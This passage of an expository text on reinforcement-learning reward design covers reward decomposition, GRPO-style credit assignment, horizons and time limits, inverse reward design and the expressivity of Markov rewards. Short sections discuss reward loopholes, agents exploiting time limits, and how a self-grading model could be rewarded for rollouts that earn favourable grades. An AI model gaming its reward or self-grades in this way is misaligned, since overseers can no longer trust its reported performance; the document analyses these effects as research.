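The values also add up if all the evaluators estimate them for a policy that acts at random. In the two-prize example, each evaluator then values waiting at about 0.43, or 0.86 in total, so the agent takes a prize. But an agent that relies on such values is short-sighted. Suppose a prize of 1 lies next to the agent and a prize of 10 lies down a corridor, where it must choose correctly among four actions three times in a row and any mistake ends the episode. A random policy has a 1 in 64 chance of getting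 through, so entering the corridor appears to be worth 0.9³ × 10/64, or about 0.11. The agent therefore takes the prize of 1, although the best policy would get 7.29.

### The hybrid reward architecture

In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues gave each component of the reward its own evaluator and added up the values. They accepted that this would generally not lead to the best policy in exchange for faster learning.

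In their first test, an agent collected five fruits, each worth 1, placed among ten possible locations on a ten-by-ten grid. They used one evaluator for each location and compared this divided version with DQN, a standard method that trains a neural network to estimate the value of the total reward. The divided version did clearly better with the same network, and it did best when the evaluators estimated the value of acting randomly. It improved further when each evaluator received only the agent's position and whether its own fruit was there, but the same restricted network made DQN worse.

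They then tried the Atari game *Ms. Pac-Man*, with a separate evaluator for every pellet, fruit and ghost. The input could take about 10⁷⁷ forms, but learning to reach one particular place in the maze involved only about a thousand states. The game started either from a fixed position or from random points in games played by people:

| Player | Fixed start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid reward architecture | 25,304 | 23,770 |
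| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Best earlier result | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| A3C, a standard method, with similar inputs | 2,423 | 589 |

Besides dividing the reward, Van Seijen and colleagues supplied the positions of the objects, encouraged the agent to explore, gave the ghosts separate weights, and reported the best of several settings. A3C also received the positions and barely benefited, so the positions alone can't explain the difference. A later version reached 999,990 points, the highest score the game can display, but only by replaying recorded moves from a fixed start.

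Laroche and colleagues compared types of evaluator on a simpler maze game. When each evaluator assumed the agent would follow that evaluator's own best policy, the agent became very unstable once they added noise. Evaluators that judged the policy the agent actually followed scored similarly and coped with the noise.

An agent can also divide the work without an arbitrator. Microsoft's *Decomposing tasks like humans* describes two agents that play Catch, a game where a paddle must catch a falling ball. One agent sees the whole screen and sends requests, while the other sees a small part of it and moves the paddle. The second agent gets a reward for catching the ball and another for following requests. When the reward for following requests was 0, the paddle arrived too late, and at 2 it tended to overshoot. At 0.1, the pair caught the ball every time and learned to play optimally three times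 as fast as a single agent. The original task has no reward for following requests, so the designer had to find a suitable amount by trial.

Reward components can be useful even when the agent doesn't add up a separate value for each one. In *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026) record the components of each reward and later recombine them, multiplying each component's weight by a factor between 1/4 and 4. About half the training updates use the original reward and half use an altered one, and an extra input indicates which reward applies. On 23 simulated control tasks with ten random seeds, this raised performance on the original reward by about 10% without extra experience. The two-prize problem doesn't arise, because the agent learns one policy for one total reward for each set of weights.

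### Comparing attempts within a group

Language-model training often does without value estimates. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model attempts the same task several times. Each attempt is a rollout, and its advantage measures how its reward R compares with the others:

A = (R − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training then makes every token in a rollout more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. For example, with rewards of 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0, the mean is 0.4, so the model learns only from the best and worst rollouts.

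*Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes two rollouts of a science experiment that both score 0.4, but for different reasons. In one, the agent fails to gather everything it needs. In the other, it gathers the right items but misinterprets the results. GRPO gives both rollouts the same advantage, so if they are below average, the second rollout's good gathering becomes less likely along with its bad reasoning. Deciding which parts of an attempt deserve the reward is called credit assignment, and *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) reviews 56 methods for it in language models. Step-level rewards help show when a failure happened, but two different failures at the same step still share one score.

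If a task already has several rewards, the designer can compare rollouts on each reward separately. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) considers two rollouts and two rewards that are each 0 or 1, where one rollout earns neither reward. GRPO adds the rewards before normalising, so it gives the better rollout an advantage of 0.71 whether it earns one reward or both. If the designer normalises each reward before adding them, the advantage is 0.71 for one reward and 1.41 for both. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves more generally that separate normalisation can distinguish between rollouts with the same weighted total, which GRPO on the weighted sum can't do. In *GDPO*'s tests on competition mathematics, normalising the rewards separately raised accuracy by up to 6.3% for one small model and 2.3% for another.

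Separate normalisation also changes what the model maximises. Suppose rollout A earns 0.1 on the first reward and 0 on the second, and rollout B earns 0 and 1. B's total is ten times A's, but normalising each reward by its own standard deviation gives the better rollout on that reward 0.71 and the other −0.71. The difference of 0.1 then counts as much as the difference of 1, and both rollouts end up with an advantage of 0. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) criticises the method for implicitly weighting the rewards.

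### Dividing one reward among skills

Terzolo and colleagues address the case where the environment gives only one reward. A designer lists the skills that the task needs and gives each a weight φ, with the weights adding up to 1. After each rollout, the model grades its own performance on every skill from 1 to 5 and names the turn that it considers decisive for that skill. These grades divide the reward. The share of skill k in rollout i is

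rᵢₖ = Rᵢ × (gᵢₖ − 1) / Σⱼ(gᵢⱼ − 1)

where g is the grade, or an equal share if every grade is 1. The advantage for a skill is its share minus the group's average share for that skill:

Aᵢₖ = rᵢₖ − r̄ₖ

For the two science rollouts, invented grades for gathering and interpreting might give these results:

| Rollout | Grades | Shares of 0.4 | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed some items | 2 and 4 | 0.1 and 0.3 | −0.1 and +0.1 |
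| Misread the results | 4 and 2 | 0.3 and 0.1 | +0.1 and −0.1 |

The method multiplies each advantage by the skill's weight and applies it mainly to tokens near the decisive turn, using a bell curve with a standard deviation of one turn. The curve averages 1 over the rollout, so it redistributes credit without changing the total. The second rollout's gathering therefore becomes more likely and its interpretation less likely, as intended.

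In the full recipe, the model also reflects on its worst rollouts and retries them from the turn it identifies as the mistake. It then trains further on the successful retries and the reflections that led to them.

### What the division changes

The shares in a rollout always add up to its reward, so if we add up the advantages for all its skills, we get

Σₖ Aᵢₖ = Rᵢ − R̄

The difference Rᵢ − R̄ is the numerator of the ordinary GRPO advantage. With K skills of equal weight, the weighted sum is (Rᵢ − R̄)/K. The recipe later divides by the standard deviation across the whole training batch, which removes the factor of K. Dividing the reward among equally weighted skills therefore leaves each rollout's overall advantage unchanged up to scale. Any gain must come from other parts of the recipe, such as where the credit falls within a rollout, the retries or the additional training.

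Which skill gets the credit can matter a great deal. In the table, each rollout has an overall advantage of 0, but its two skills get opposite signals. However, dividing reward by skill works only if there is some reward to share. FrozenLake, one of the benchmarks, gives a reward of 1 for crossing a grid safely and 0 otherwise. Every skill's share of a failed rollout is therefore 0 whatever the grades, so no skill in that rollout can have a positive advantage. If the agent recognised every hazard but ran out of time, it gets no credit for recognising them.

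A skill's share also depends on the grades of the other skills in the same rollout. Suppose two rollouts both earn a reward of 1. The first is graded 5 on both skills, while the second is graded 5 on the first skill and 1 on the other. Their shares for the first skill are 0.5 and 1, so the first rollout gets an advantage of −0.25 for that skill despite performing it perfectly.

### Does the fixed total remove the incentive to misgrade?

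A model that grades itself might learn to inflate its grades. Terzolo and colleagues argue that their method removes this "moral hazard" because the grades only divide the environment's reward between skills and don't change the total.

That is true of the shares but not of the weighted sum that the model trains on. Suppose two skills have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and a rollout earns a reward of 0.4. The rollout counts as 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 if the grades assign all of the reward to the first skill, but as 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 if they assign it all to the second. The grades can even reverse the order of two rollouts, since a reward of 0.5 assigned entirely to the second skill counts as 0.15, which is less than the 0.28 for a reward of 0.4 assigned to the first. With equal weights of 0.5, a reward of 0.4 would count as 0.2 however it was assigned.

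All four benchmarks use unequal weights. On FrozenLake, planning a route has a weight of 0.35 and staying off the edges of the grid has 0.10, so a success could count for anywhere from 0.10 to 0.35. Terzolo and colleagues track the correlation between their rollout advantages and ordinary GRPO advantages, and they interpret a value near 0.6 as a sign that the division adds information. Within a group, the correlation can fall below 1 only because the weights are unequal, and this inequality is also why the grades affect the total.

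The policy update applies to the rollouts, so it doesn't directly reinforce generous grades, but it does reinforce rollouts that lead to favourable grades. If an agent describes its route at length and the grader gives more credit for route planning as a result, the rollout gets a larger advantage even if the route is no better. The benchmark scores come from simulators, answer checks and a separate judge model, so self-grades can't have inflated them directly.

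A designer could make each rollout's overall advantage depend only on its reward again by applying the weights earlier. She would make each share proportional to φₖ(gᵢₖ − 1) and add up the advantages without further weighting. The weights would then affect only which parts of the rollout get the credit.

### The four benchmarks

Terzolo and colleagues trained a model with four billion parameters on each benchmark and compared the full recipe with ordinary GRPO:

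| Benchmark | Turn limit | Relative gain in score | Change in time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld (simulated science experiments) | 30 | 26.7% ± 4.8% | −10.9% |
| FrozenLake (crossing a grid with holes) | 10 | 11.7% ± 3.8% | +139.0% |
| HotpotQA (questions that need several searches) | 5 | 1.9% ± 5.1% | +125.9% |
| DeepResearch (long answers with citations) | 10 | 0.7% ± 1.7% | +64.0% |

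The absolute gain was 11.5 points on ScienceWorld (95% interval 9.8 to 13.3) and 9.8 points on FrozenLake (95% interval 7.0 to 12.8). The gains on HotpotQA and DeepResearch were too small to distinguish from zero.

These intervals show how much the results might change with a different sample of test tasks. They don't include variation between training runs with different random seeds, which can be large in reinforcement learning, so they make the gains look more certain than they are. Each score is the best that a run reached in tests every ten steps. Both methods got the same number of training steps, but on FrozenLake each step of the new recipe took 2.4 times as long.

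Terzolo and colleagues quote gains only over ordinary GRPO, so those gains include whatever the retries and additional training contributed. They also trained a version with retries and ordinary advantages, which is a better comparison for judging the division itself. A run with equal weights, and another with the grades shuffled at random, would help show how much of the gain depends on the model's judgement of its skills.

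The two clear gains came where Terzolo and colleagues expected, on tasks where a rollout's skills often had advantages of opposite sign. On ScienceWorld, the decisive turns were also far apart, at about turn 2 for breaking down the goal, turn 5 for finding objects, and turns 11 to 13 for carrying out and interpreting the experiment. When they instead defined skills as general abilities, such as reasoning and tool use, the grader tended to name the same turn for all of them, so the method had little to divide. They therefore recommend choosing skills that correspond to successive stages of the task. On HotpotQA, for example, the agent plans its search, revises it, extracts the evidence and then supports its answer, so dividing reward by skill largely divides it by time as well.

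## How do the designer's choices of payoff, horizon and episode change the objective?

The same informal task can become several different problems, depending on what the designer rewards, how far ahead the agent looks and when an episode ends. An agent asked to "find a low value" should behave differently if every value counts than if only the last one does. Settings that look purely technical, such as a penalty per step or a time limit, can also change which policy is best. Researchers have proposed ways to turn a person's objectives into a payoff rule, but most of the evidence for them comes from simulations.

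### What counts as finding a low value?

Hutter gives an example with an unknown function of two inputs, 0 and 1. Each input has a fixed value of 1, 2, 3 or 4, all equally likely. The agent has tried input 0 and got 2. It can now repeat input 0 and be certain of getting 2 again, or try input 1, whose expected value is 2.5.

An agent that minimises only the next value repeats input 0. It learns nothing from this, so it faces the same choice at the next trial and never tries input 1, even though there is a one in four chance that input 1 would return 1 every time.

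An agent that looks further ahead also considers how it could use the new information. Once it knows both values, it can keep using the input with the lower value. That value is 1 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, or 1.75 on average. Suppose m trials remain and the agent minimises the expected sum of the values. Repeating input 0 gives a total of 2m, while trying input 1 first gives 2.5 + 1.75(m − 1) on average. The totals are equal at three trials, so trying input 1 lowers the expected total only when more than three remain.

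Hutter's longer treatment of 2000 also considers versions where only the last value counts, or only the best one found:

| What counts | Repeating input 0 | Trying input 1 first | When trying input 1 pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next value | 2 | 2.5 | Never |
| The sum of m values | 2m | 2.5 + 1.75(m − 1) | At least four trials left |
| The last value | 2 | 1.75, if another trial follows | At least two trials left |
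| The best value found | 2 | 1.75 | At once, even on the last trial |

In a further version, later trials count for more than earlier ones. Hutter derives a general rule for when a new input is worth trying. The agent divides the total weight of the remaining trials, including the current one, by the weight of the current trial. The result must be larger than the average loss from the new input divided by the average gain. Here the average loss is 0.75 and the average gain is 0.25, so the threshold is 3. If each trial counts twice as much as the one before, the agent should try input 1 when at least three trials remain.

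Which version is right depends on what the designer wants the values for. Hutter thinks that the last value is probably what matters in most applications, such as finding a molecule that tastes as much like strawberry as possible. If the agent shows paintings to someone who has to look at every one, he suggests that the sum may be better. The best value found is not a sum, but a designer can still turn it into one by paying the agent for each improvement on its record. (Not every task has such a translation.)

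The payoff that fits the task best may also be the hardest to learn from. If only the last value counts, every reward before the last trial is zero, so an agent that has to work out its task from the rewards cannot know that it should lower the values it sees. Hutter notes that it could learn this by minimising many functions one after another. If the sum of the values counts instead, the agent gets a useful reward at every trial.

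### Turning games and examples into rewards

For a game like chess, Hutter sets the final reward at 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. If the agent knows the rules and faces a perfect opponent, maximising this reward leads to minimax play, choosing the move with the best guaranteed outcome. If it doesn't know the rules, it has to discover them from the results. Each result carries at most log₂ 3 (about 1.58) bits of information, and much less at first, because the agent loses nearly every game.

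The designer can speed up learning by counting an illegal move as an immediate loss. Hutter expects that an agent would then quickly learn which moves are legal, and later learn to recognise losing positions and delay defeat. It might get its first win by luck, or by guessing that checkmating the opponent is good because being checkmated is bad. He also suggests rewarding good moves during the game, and raising the standard as the agent improves so that about half its moves count as good. That proportion gives the agent the most information, but the extra rewards change the payoff. Unless they come from a potential, an agent might prefer a long game with many good moves to a quick win.

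The reward for a draw determines how much risk the agent should take. Suppose it can force a draw or try an attack that wins 40% of the time and loses otherwise. Under Hutter's payoffs, the attack is worth −0.2, so the agent should take the draw. Under football league scoring, with 3 points for a win and 1 for a draw, the attack is worth 1.2, so the agent should try it. A reward for abstaining from a question works the same way. If a right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −3, the agent should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. If a wrong answer also scores 0, the agent should always guess.

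Hutter points out that when a series of games shares a fixed total number of moves, the weaker player tries to prolong games to lose fewer of them, while the stronger player may prefer a quick draw to a long win.

Learning from examples can also be posed as a reward problem. In Hutter's version, the agent sees pairs such as an object and its colour, and sometimes an object with a question mark. It receives 1 if its next output is a correct answer and 0 otherwise. It isn't told what the pairs are for, so it has to learn from the rewards that it should answer the questions and that it can use the pairs to work out the answers.

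Hutter argues informally that this is much easier than learning the answers from rewards. The agent can learn the relation between objects and colours from the pairs alone, so it needs rewards only to learn how to use that relation, which takes about the same amount of information however complicated the relation is. For example, if a question has 100 equally likely answers, seeing the right one gives the agent 6.6 bits, while finding out whether a guess was right gives it about 0.08 bits on average.

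### Step costs and discounts

With a penalty of 1 per move and γ = 0.9, the coffee robot takes the safe route rather than the risky short cut. If the designer raises the penalty to 3 to speed up deliveries, the safe route is worth 2.4 and the short cut 3.3, so the robot takes the short cut and spills nearly a third of the coffee. The robot switches routes at a penalty of 2 per move.

Lowering the discount factor has the same effect. With the original penalty of 1, the robot takes the short cut whenever γ is below 0.8. The discount factor also affects exploration. In an endless version of the two-input problem, the weights of the remaining trials add up to 1/(1 − γ) times the weight of the current one. Trying the second input is worthwhile only if this multiple is more than 3, so an agent with γ below 2/3 never tries it.

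Hutter objects that any fixed γ introduces an arbitrary time scale of about 1/(1 − γ) steps, but using no discount can be worse. In an example from his later article, an agent that works s days in a row can then take s² days of holiday, and it gets a reward of 1 for each day of holiday and nothing for work. If the agent lives for 110 days, it should work for 10 and then rest for 100, for a total reward of 100. Alternating two days of work with four days off would give it only about 73. If it lives for 10,100 days, it should work for the first 100. The first stretch of work keeps growing as the lifetime grows, so in the limit the agent works for ever and gets nothing.

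Maximising the long-run average reward doesn't solve the problem in general. No finite number of steps affects the average, so an agent could waste its first million days without lowering it. Hutter also considers discounts under which the agent's horizon grows with its age, and compares this to people, who at age k rarely plan much more than k years ahead. He leaves open whether the choice of horizon is a minor detail or a central problem for planning.

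### Time limits and endings

Designers often stop an episode after a fixed number of steps. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons for this. The limit may be part of the task, as in a race where a robot must get as far as possible in a minute. Or it may serve only to help training, because frequent restarts give the agent more varied experience.

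In the simplest example, an agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0, or jump into a trap for a reward of 1. Once in the trap, it loses 1 at every step. If the episode has a fixed length, the agent should wait until the last step and then jump. If the episode goes on indefinitely without a discount, the agent should never jump. An agent that can't tell how much time is left can't learn to jump at the last step. When the time limit is part of the task, the designer should therefore include the remaining time in what the agent observes.

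A deadline can also make risks worthwhile. In another of their examples, a car waits in a slow queue and receives a reward of 1 if it reaches an exit. Staying in the queue moves it forward one place half the time. Overtaking moves it forward 80% of the time but causes a crash 10% of the time. If the car is one place from the exit with one step left, it should overtake, because that gives it an 80% chance of reaching the exit instead of 50%. With ten steps left, staying in the queue gives it a 99.9% chance.

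They also trained agents in a gridworld with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite one. Each move costs 1, standing still costs nothing, and a time limit ends the episode after three steps. An agent that starts four moves from the nearest goal can't reach it, so it gets −3 for trying and 0 for standing still. Agents that observed the remaining time learned to go to the nearest goal if they could reach it and to stand still otherwise. Agents that didn't observe it headed for the nearest goal even when they couldn't reach it in time. When the researchers treated the time limit as only a training convenience, the agents headed for the more rewarding goal.

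To treat a limit in this way, the designer adds the estimated value of the last state whenever the timer stops an episode. This is the same end value that a subtask needs. If she leaves it out, the agent learns as though no reward could follow the time limit. In tests with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, agents that observed the time learned to throw themselves forward at the end. This gained distance but made them fall, so the policy suits a timed race but not continued movement. When Pardo and colleagues added end values, a robot trained in episodes of 200 steps learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports significant improvements from the same correction on other simulated robots, especially those that often reach the time limit. It also notes that published work often doesn't document how it handles episode endings.

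When an episode really ends, the agent gets no further reward, so whether ending is good or bad for it depends on the rewards it would otherwise get. Suppose the coffee robot loses 1 at every step, even when standing still, and the lab is 20 moves away. Without discounting, delivering the coffee is worth 10 − 20 = −10, so the robot does better by spilling it straight away, which ends the episode at −1. A reward for every step survived instead encourages the agent to prolong the episode. In one of Pardo and colleagues' experiments, an undiscounted agent that couldn't observe the time learned to stay in place and collect its bonus for staying alive.

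### Treating the written reward as evidence

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects cases where agents did what the payoff rule rewarded but not what researchers wanted. It warns against simply blaming the designer. Experienced developers expect most reward functions to have loopholes, which often depend on details of the environment, the observations or the available actions. The collection advises testing any new objective repeatedly and continuing to distrust it afterwards.

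*RDA* (2026) includes these details in its definition of reward design. The designer starts from an instruction, and looks for the reward function whose trained policy best matches it in a given environment with a given learning algorithm. The same instruction may therefore need different reward functions for different robots or training methods. (What a trained agent actually pursues is a further question.)

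Inverse reward design uses the reward function a designer has written to infer what she probably meant. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly, preferably over dirt rather than grass. She considers only dirt and grass, so her reward function doesn't penalise lava. When the robot later comes across lava, it drives straight into it.

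Their method assumes that Alice's function leads to good behaviour, by her own standards, in the environment she designed it for. Formally, the probability that she writes a particular function is proportional to

exp(β × expected true reward)

The true reward is what the designer really wants. The expectation is over the robot's behaviour when it follows the written function in the training environment, and β measures how good she is at writing reward functions. The robot uses Bayes' rule to combine these probabilities with its initial beliefs and work out what she probably wants.

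Suppose the robot initially assigns a 50% chance to lava being harmless, and Alice could have written a function that ignores lava or one that avoids it. If the training environment has no lava, both functions produce the same behaviour there. Her choice between them is then no evidence about whether lava is harmless, so the robot stays at 50%.

Suppose the training environment did have lava on the shortest route. The true reward for crossing it is 10 if lava is harmless and −90 if it isn't, while the reward for going round is 6. With β = 1, Alice would ignore lava 98% of the time if it were harmless and almost never if it were dangerous. If she ignored it, the robot can be almost certain that lava is safe to cross.

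The robot also has to decide what to do when it remains unsure. If it gave only a 1% chance that lava was dangerous, crossing would still be worth 9 on average, compared with 6 for going round. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine the method with risk-averse planning, which puts more weight on bad possibilities than a simple average does. The drawback is that the robot will also avoid safe terrain that was missing from its training.

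The exact calculation is usually impractical because it requires solving a planning problem for every function Alice might have written. One approximation uses a random sample of these functions. Another computes how the robot would behave in the training environment under the function Alice wrote, then treats that behaviour as demonstrations by Alice. A larger β corresponds to more demonstrations.

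Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in gridworlds with grass, dirt, lava and a target. In some versions, the designer had no feature for lava, so the robot had to detect from its raw observations that something was unfamiliar. In others, two sensors that had always agreed in training gave different readings. The researchers report that the method did substantially better than following the written reward literally. The method assumes that Alice's function works well in training, and in these tests it did. If the function contains a mistake about a familiar situation, a robot that trusts it may treat the mistake as what Alice intended.

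*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) makes explicit that the method also needs to know which functions the designer could have chosen from. A follow-up, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), lets her write a separate reward function for each training environment, instead of one that works in all of them, and then combines these functions as separate pieces of evidence about what she wants. According to the paper, this is less work for designers and leads to better performance.

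### From objectives to a payoff rule

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, start earlier, with a task described in ordinary language. The designer lists her objectives and asks why each one matters, until she reaches objectives she wants for their own sake. For a car journey, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both become "minimise time". She then chooses something measurable for each objective, such as trip time in seconds. If an agent could easily game one measure, Shi and Knox recommend using several, so that the agent can satisfy all of them only by doing roughly what the designer wants.

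The designer next shortens the list by drawing a graph of which measures cause which others and giving each measure a cost. A measure is covered if she includes it in the reward or if all its causes are covered. An algorithm then finds the set with the lowest total cost that covers everything she cares about. Suppose collisions cost 10 to measure, and the graph lists speed and following distance as their only causes, at costs of 2 and 1. The algorithm chooses speed and following distance, for a total cost of 3.

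Shi and Knox criticise reward functions that encode people's ideas about how to do a task instead of the outcome they want, but replacing collisions with their causes makes the reward more like the ones they criticise. The agent can also crash while driving at the right speed and distance if the graph leaves out a cause, such as worn brakes.

The last step sets the weights by asking the designer to compare imaginary outcomes. Suppose a minute of her time is worth between $0 and $2. The first question could be whether she would pay $10 to save ten minutes. Her answer halves the range, and ten such answers narrow it to a width of about $0.002. With n measures, the number of questions grows roughly in proportion to n log(n/ε), where ε is the error she will accept.

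Each question splits the weights that are still possible, so her answers can't contradict one another. Shi and Knox present this as an advantage, but it also means the method can't detect a mistake. If a minute is really worth $0.80 and she wrongly answers yes to the first question, the method rules out everything below $1, and none of her later answers can restore $0.80. The paper proves results about its algorithms and the number of questions, but includes no experiment or user study. It therefore doesn't show that people can answer such questions reliably, or that agents trained on the resulting rewards behave as intended.

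A related method does have experimental results. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) have two language models discuss a task, one as the stakeholder and the other as a facilitator, and write code for a few measures. The method then weights these measures using comparisons between imagined outcomes, so it needs no trials in the real environment. They tested it on simulated pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and motorway driving, with comparisons from either a known "true" reward function or a language model given a description of the objectives.

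Each learned reward function was judged by how closely its ranking of 500 recorded runs agreed with the true function's. The method's reward functions agreed more closely than those a language model wrote directly, even when that model had an extremely detailed description of the true reward. Such descriptions often led to no better agreement than no description at all. People didn't make any of the comparisons, so the results don't show how well the method copes with human inconsistency. Good agreement on recorded runs also doesn't rule out loopholes, because an agent trained on the learned reward may find behaviour unlike anything in the 500 runs.

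A language model can also add a user's preferences to a task reward that a programmer has already written. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026), the model writes code for extra rewards, which can depend on which subtask the agent has just finished. A user can therefore ask for subtasks in a particular order, such as wiping the table before sweeping the floor. The extra rewards are meant to change which policy is best, so they shouldn't be potential-based. The designer has to decide how much of the original reward the agent may give up to satisfy the user.

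## Which tasks can a reward function express?

A designer can write a suitable reward function for many tasks, but some tasks have none if each reward can depend only on the current step. The designer can often fix this by adding a record of earlier events to the state, but this doesn't work for every goal. For example, no single reward function can put safety ahead of any amount of speed in every environment. Researchers disagree about how much such cases matter.

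### The reward hypothesis

In 2004, Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, the claim that maximising an expected sum of rewards captures all goals and purposes. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) explains its importance using John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If the hypothesis and the definition are both right, building an agent that maximises reward well is enough to build artificial intelligence.

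In "Reward is Enough" (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities, such as perception and language, serve the maximisation of reward. This related claim is about where abilities come from, whereas the reward hypothesis is about which goals a designer can write down.

### Three notions of a task

To test the reward hypothesis, we need a way to describe a task without already using a reward function. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, use three:

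| Notion of a task | What the designer specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Set of acceptable policies | Which policies are good enough | Any route that avoids the crowded room |
| Ordering of policies | Which policies are better than which others | Delivering beats standing still, which beats spilling |
| Ordering of trajectories | Which sequences of states and actions are better than which others | Coffee within 30 steps or, failing that, a full cup within 20 |

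The orderings can be partial, so the designer may leave some pairs unranked. She can also use them to rank behaviours other than the best one. In a grid with a goal square and a fire, for example, she can rank walking into the fire below standing still, which naming only the best policy wouldn't settle.

A reward function expresses an ordering of policies or trajectories if their returns rank them in that order. It expresses a set of acceptable policies if each policy in the set has a higher expected return from the start state than every policy outside it. The strict version also requires all the acceptable policies to have the same expected return.

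Abel and colleagues prove that, for each notion, some tasks in some environments have no Markov reward function. A reward function is Markov if each reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. In one fairly trivial kind of failure, two policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches, so they have the same return and no reward can rank one above the other.

Another of their examples is a grid in which the agent must always move in the same direction, though any direction is acceptable. If every move succeeds, unreachable states are again part of the problem. An agent that always moves left never leaves its row, so its return doesn't depend on what it would do in the other rows.

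### Two switches

A task can also be impossible to express when the agent visits every state. Suppose a robot passes two switches in turn and sets each one up or down. It passes both whatever it does, and its state records only which switch it is at. The designer accepts both up or both down, but not a mixture. (Abel and colleagues use the opposite task, in which the two actions must differ. Swapping the labels at one switch turns one task into the other.)

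If the robot takes action a at the first switch and b at the second, its return is

V(a, b) = r₁(a) + γr₂(b)

The two acceptable policies together are worth

V(up, up) + V(down, down) = r₁(up) + γr₂(up) + r₁(down) + γr₂(down)

The values of the two mixed policies add up to the same four terms as those of the two acceptable policies. The pairs therefore always have the same total, so the acceptable policies can't both be worth more than both mixed ones. For example, without discounting, a reward of 1 for each "up" gives 2 for up-up, 0 for down-down and 1 for each mixed policy. Changing the discount doesn't help, because γ multiplies the same terms in both totals.

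The designer can still get an acceptable result by rewarding only "up", since the robot will then set both switches up. But if the first switch sticks in the down position, the robot will still set the second one up, and the switches won't match. It gets 1 for setting the second switch up and no reward for making the two match.

Recording the first action in the state solves the problem. The designer splits the state "at the second switch" in two, according to how the robot set the first switch, and gives a reward of 1 if the second setting matches the first. Up-up and down-down are now worth γ each, and the mixed settings are worth 0. If the first switch sticks in the down position, the robot sets the second one down too.

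### Testing whether a reward function exists

Abel and colleagues also provide an algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward function or determines that none exists. A policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards, where each weight is the expected discounted number of times the policy collects that reward. Once the algorithm calculates these weights, each of the designer's requirements becomes a linear equation or inequality in the unknown rewards. Linear programming can then solve this system efficiently.

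For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm compares them with every policy that differs from one of them in a single state. It requires the acceptable policies to have equal values and these neighbours to be worse by at least some amount ε. If it can make ε positive, it returns the rewards that do so.

In the two-switch task, the neighbours of up-up and down-down are the two mixed policies. If each mixed policy is worth ε less than the acceptable policies, the two mixed policies together are worth 2ε less than the two acceptable ones. But the two totals are equal, so ε can't be positive.

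The test takes polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. But the input can be large. A grid with only ten squares and four moves has about a million policies, so a designer could hardly write out a complete ordering of them. The result also assumes that rewards can be any number. If the designer must choose them from a fixed, finite list, the problem becomes NP-hard, and nobody knows an efficient method that always works.

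Abel and colleagues prove that a task may have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single function that works in all of them. Their paper *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* suggests testing whether a suitable reward function exists to find out whether the state leaves out something the task requires.

To see how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some of the sets had no reward function that could express them. The share of expressible sets was larger when the acceptable policies could differ in value, and it fell as those policies became less alike. Random sets probably aren't typical of what designers want, so these shares don't show how often the problem arises in practice.

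They also tested a reward function that the algorithm had designed. In a grid where moves slip 35% of the time, they counted only two policies as acceptable, both extremely cautious near a fire. An agent trained on the designed rewards quickly learned one of them. With the usual rewards of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, the agent learned a slightly different policy, because those rewards don't make such extreme caution optimal.

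### Reward machines

A reward machine is a diagram that keeps the kind of record the two-switch robot needed. It has its own states, joined by arrows labelled with events and rewards. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) credits the idea to Icarte and colleagues.

Suppose a robot has to visit the mail room and then the office, and its state is only its position on a grid of 25 squares. A reward for entering the office would also go to a robot that skipped the mail room. This machine avoids that:

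```
         mail room              office
  (A) --------------> (B) --------------> (done)
         reward 0               reward 1
```

All other events leave the machine's state unchanged. If the agent knows both its position and the machine's state, it faces an ordinary Markov decision process with 25 × 2 = 50 states before the errand is done.

The diagram also divides the errand into subtasks. In A the robot has to reach the mail room, and in B it has to reach the office. Each subtask ends when the machine changes state. The designer gets this split just by describing the task, but the agent still has to learn the value of each end state.

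An agent that has the diagram can learn more from each step. If the robot enters the office while the machine is in A, it gets no reward, but the agent can work out that the same move in B would have earned 1 and update its values for both cases.

Designers can also describe such errands in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as F ("eventually") and G ("always") to ordinary logic:

F(mail room ∧ F office) ∧ G ¬stairs

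This means that the robot must be in the mail room at some point, be in the office at that point or later, and never be on the stairs. If the errand ends at the office, a reward machine can express the same task with one extra state for failure. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare the expressive power of these descriptions to that of regular expressions, the patterns that finite machines can recognise. A finite machine can't count without limit, so it can't express "visit the office exactly as often as the mail room" unless the number of visits is capped.

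### Subtasks in any order

Reward machines become unwieldy when the agent may do the subtasks in any order. Here is how many states a machine needs if the robot must visit several rooms, depending on what the machine records:

| Rooms to visit | Records the order of visits | Records only which rooms remain | Separate subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
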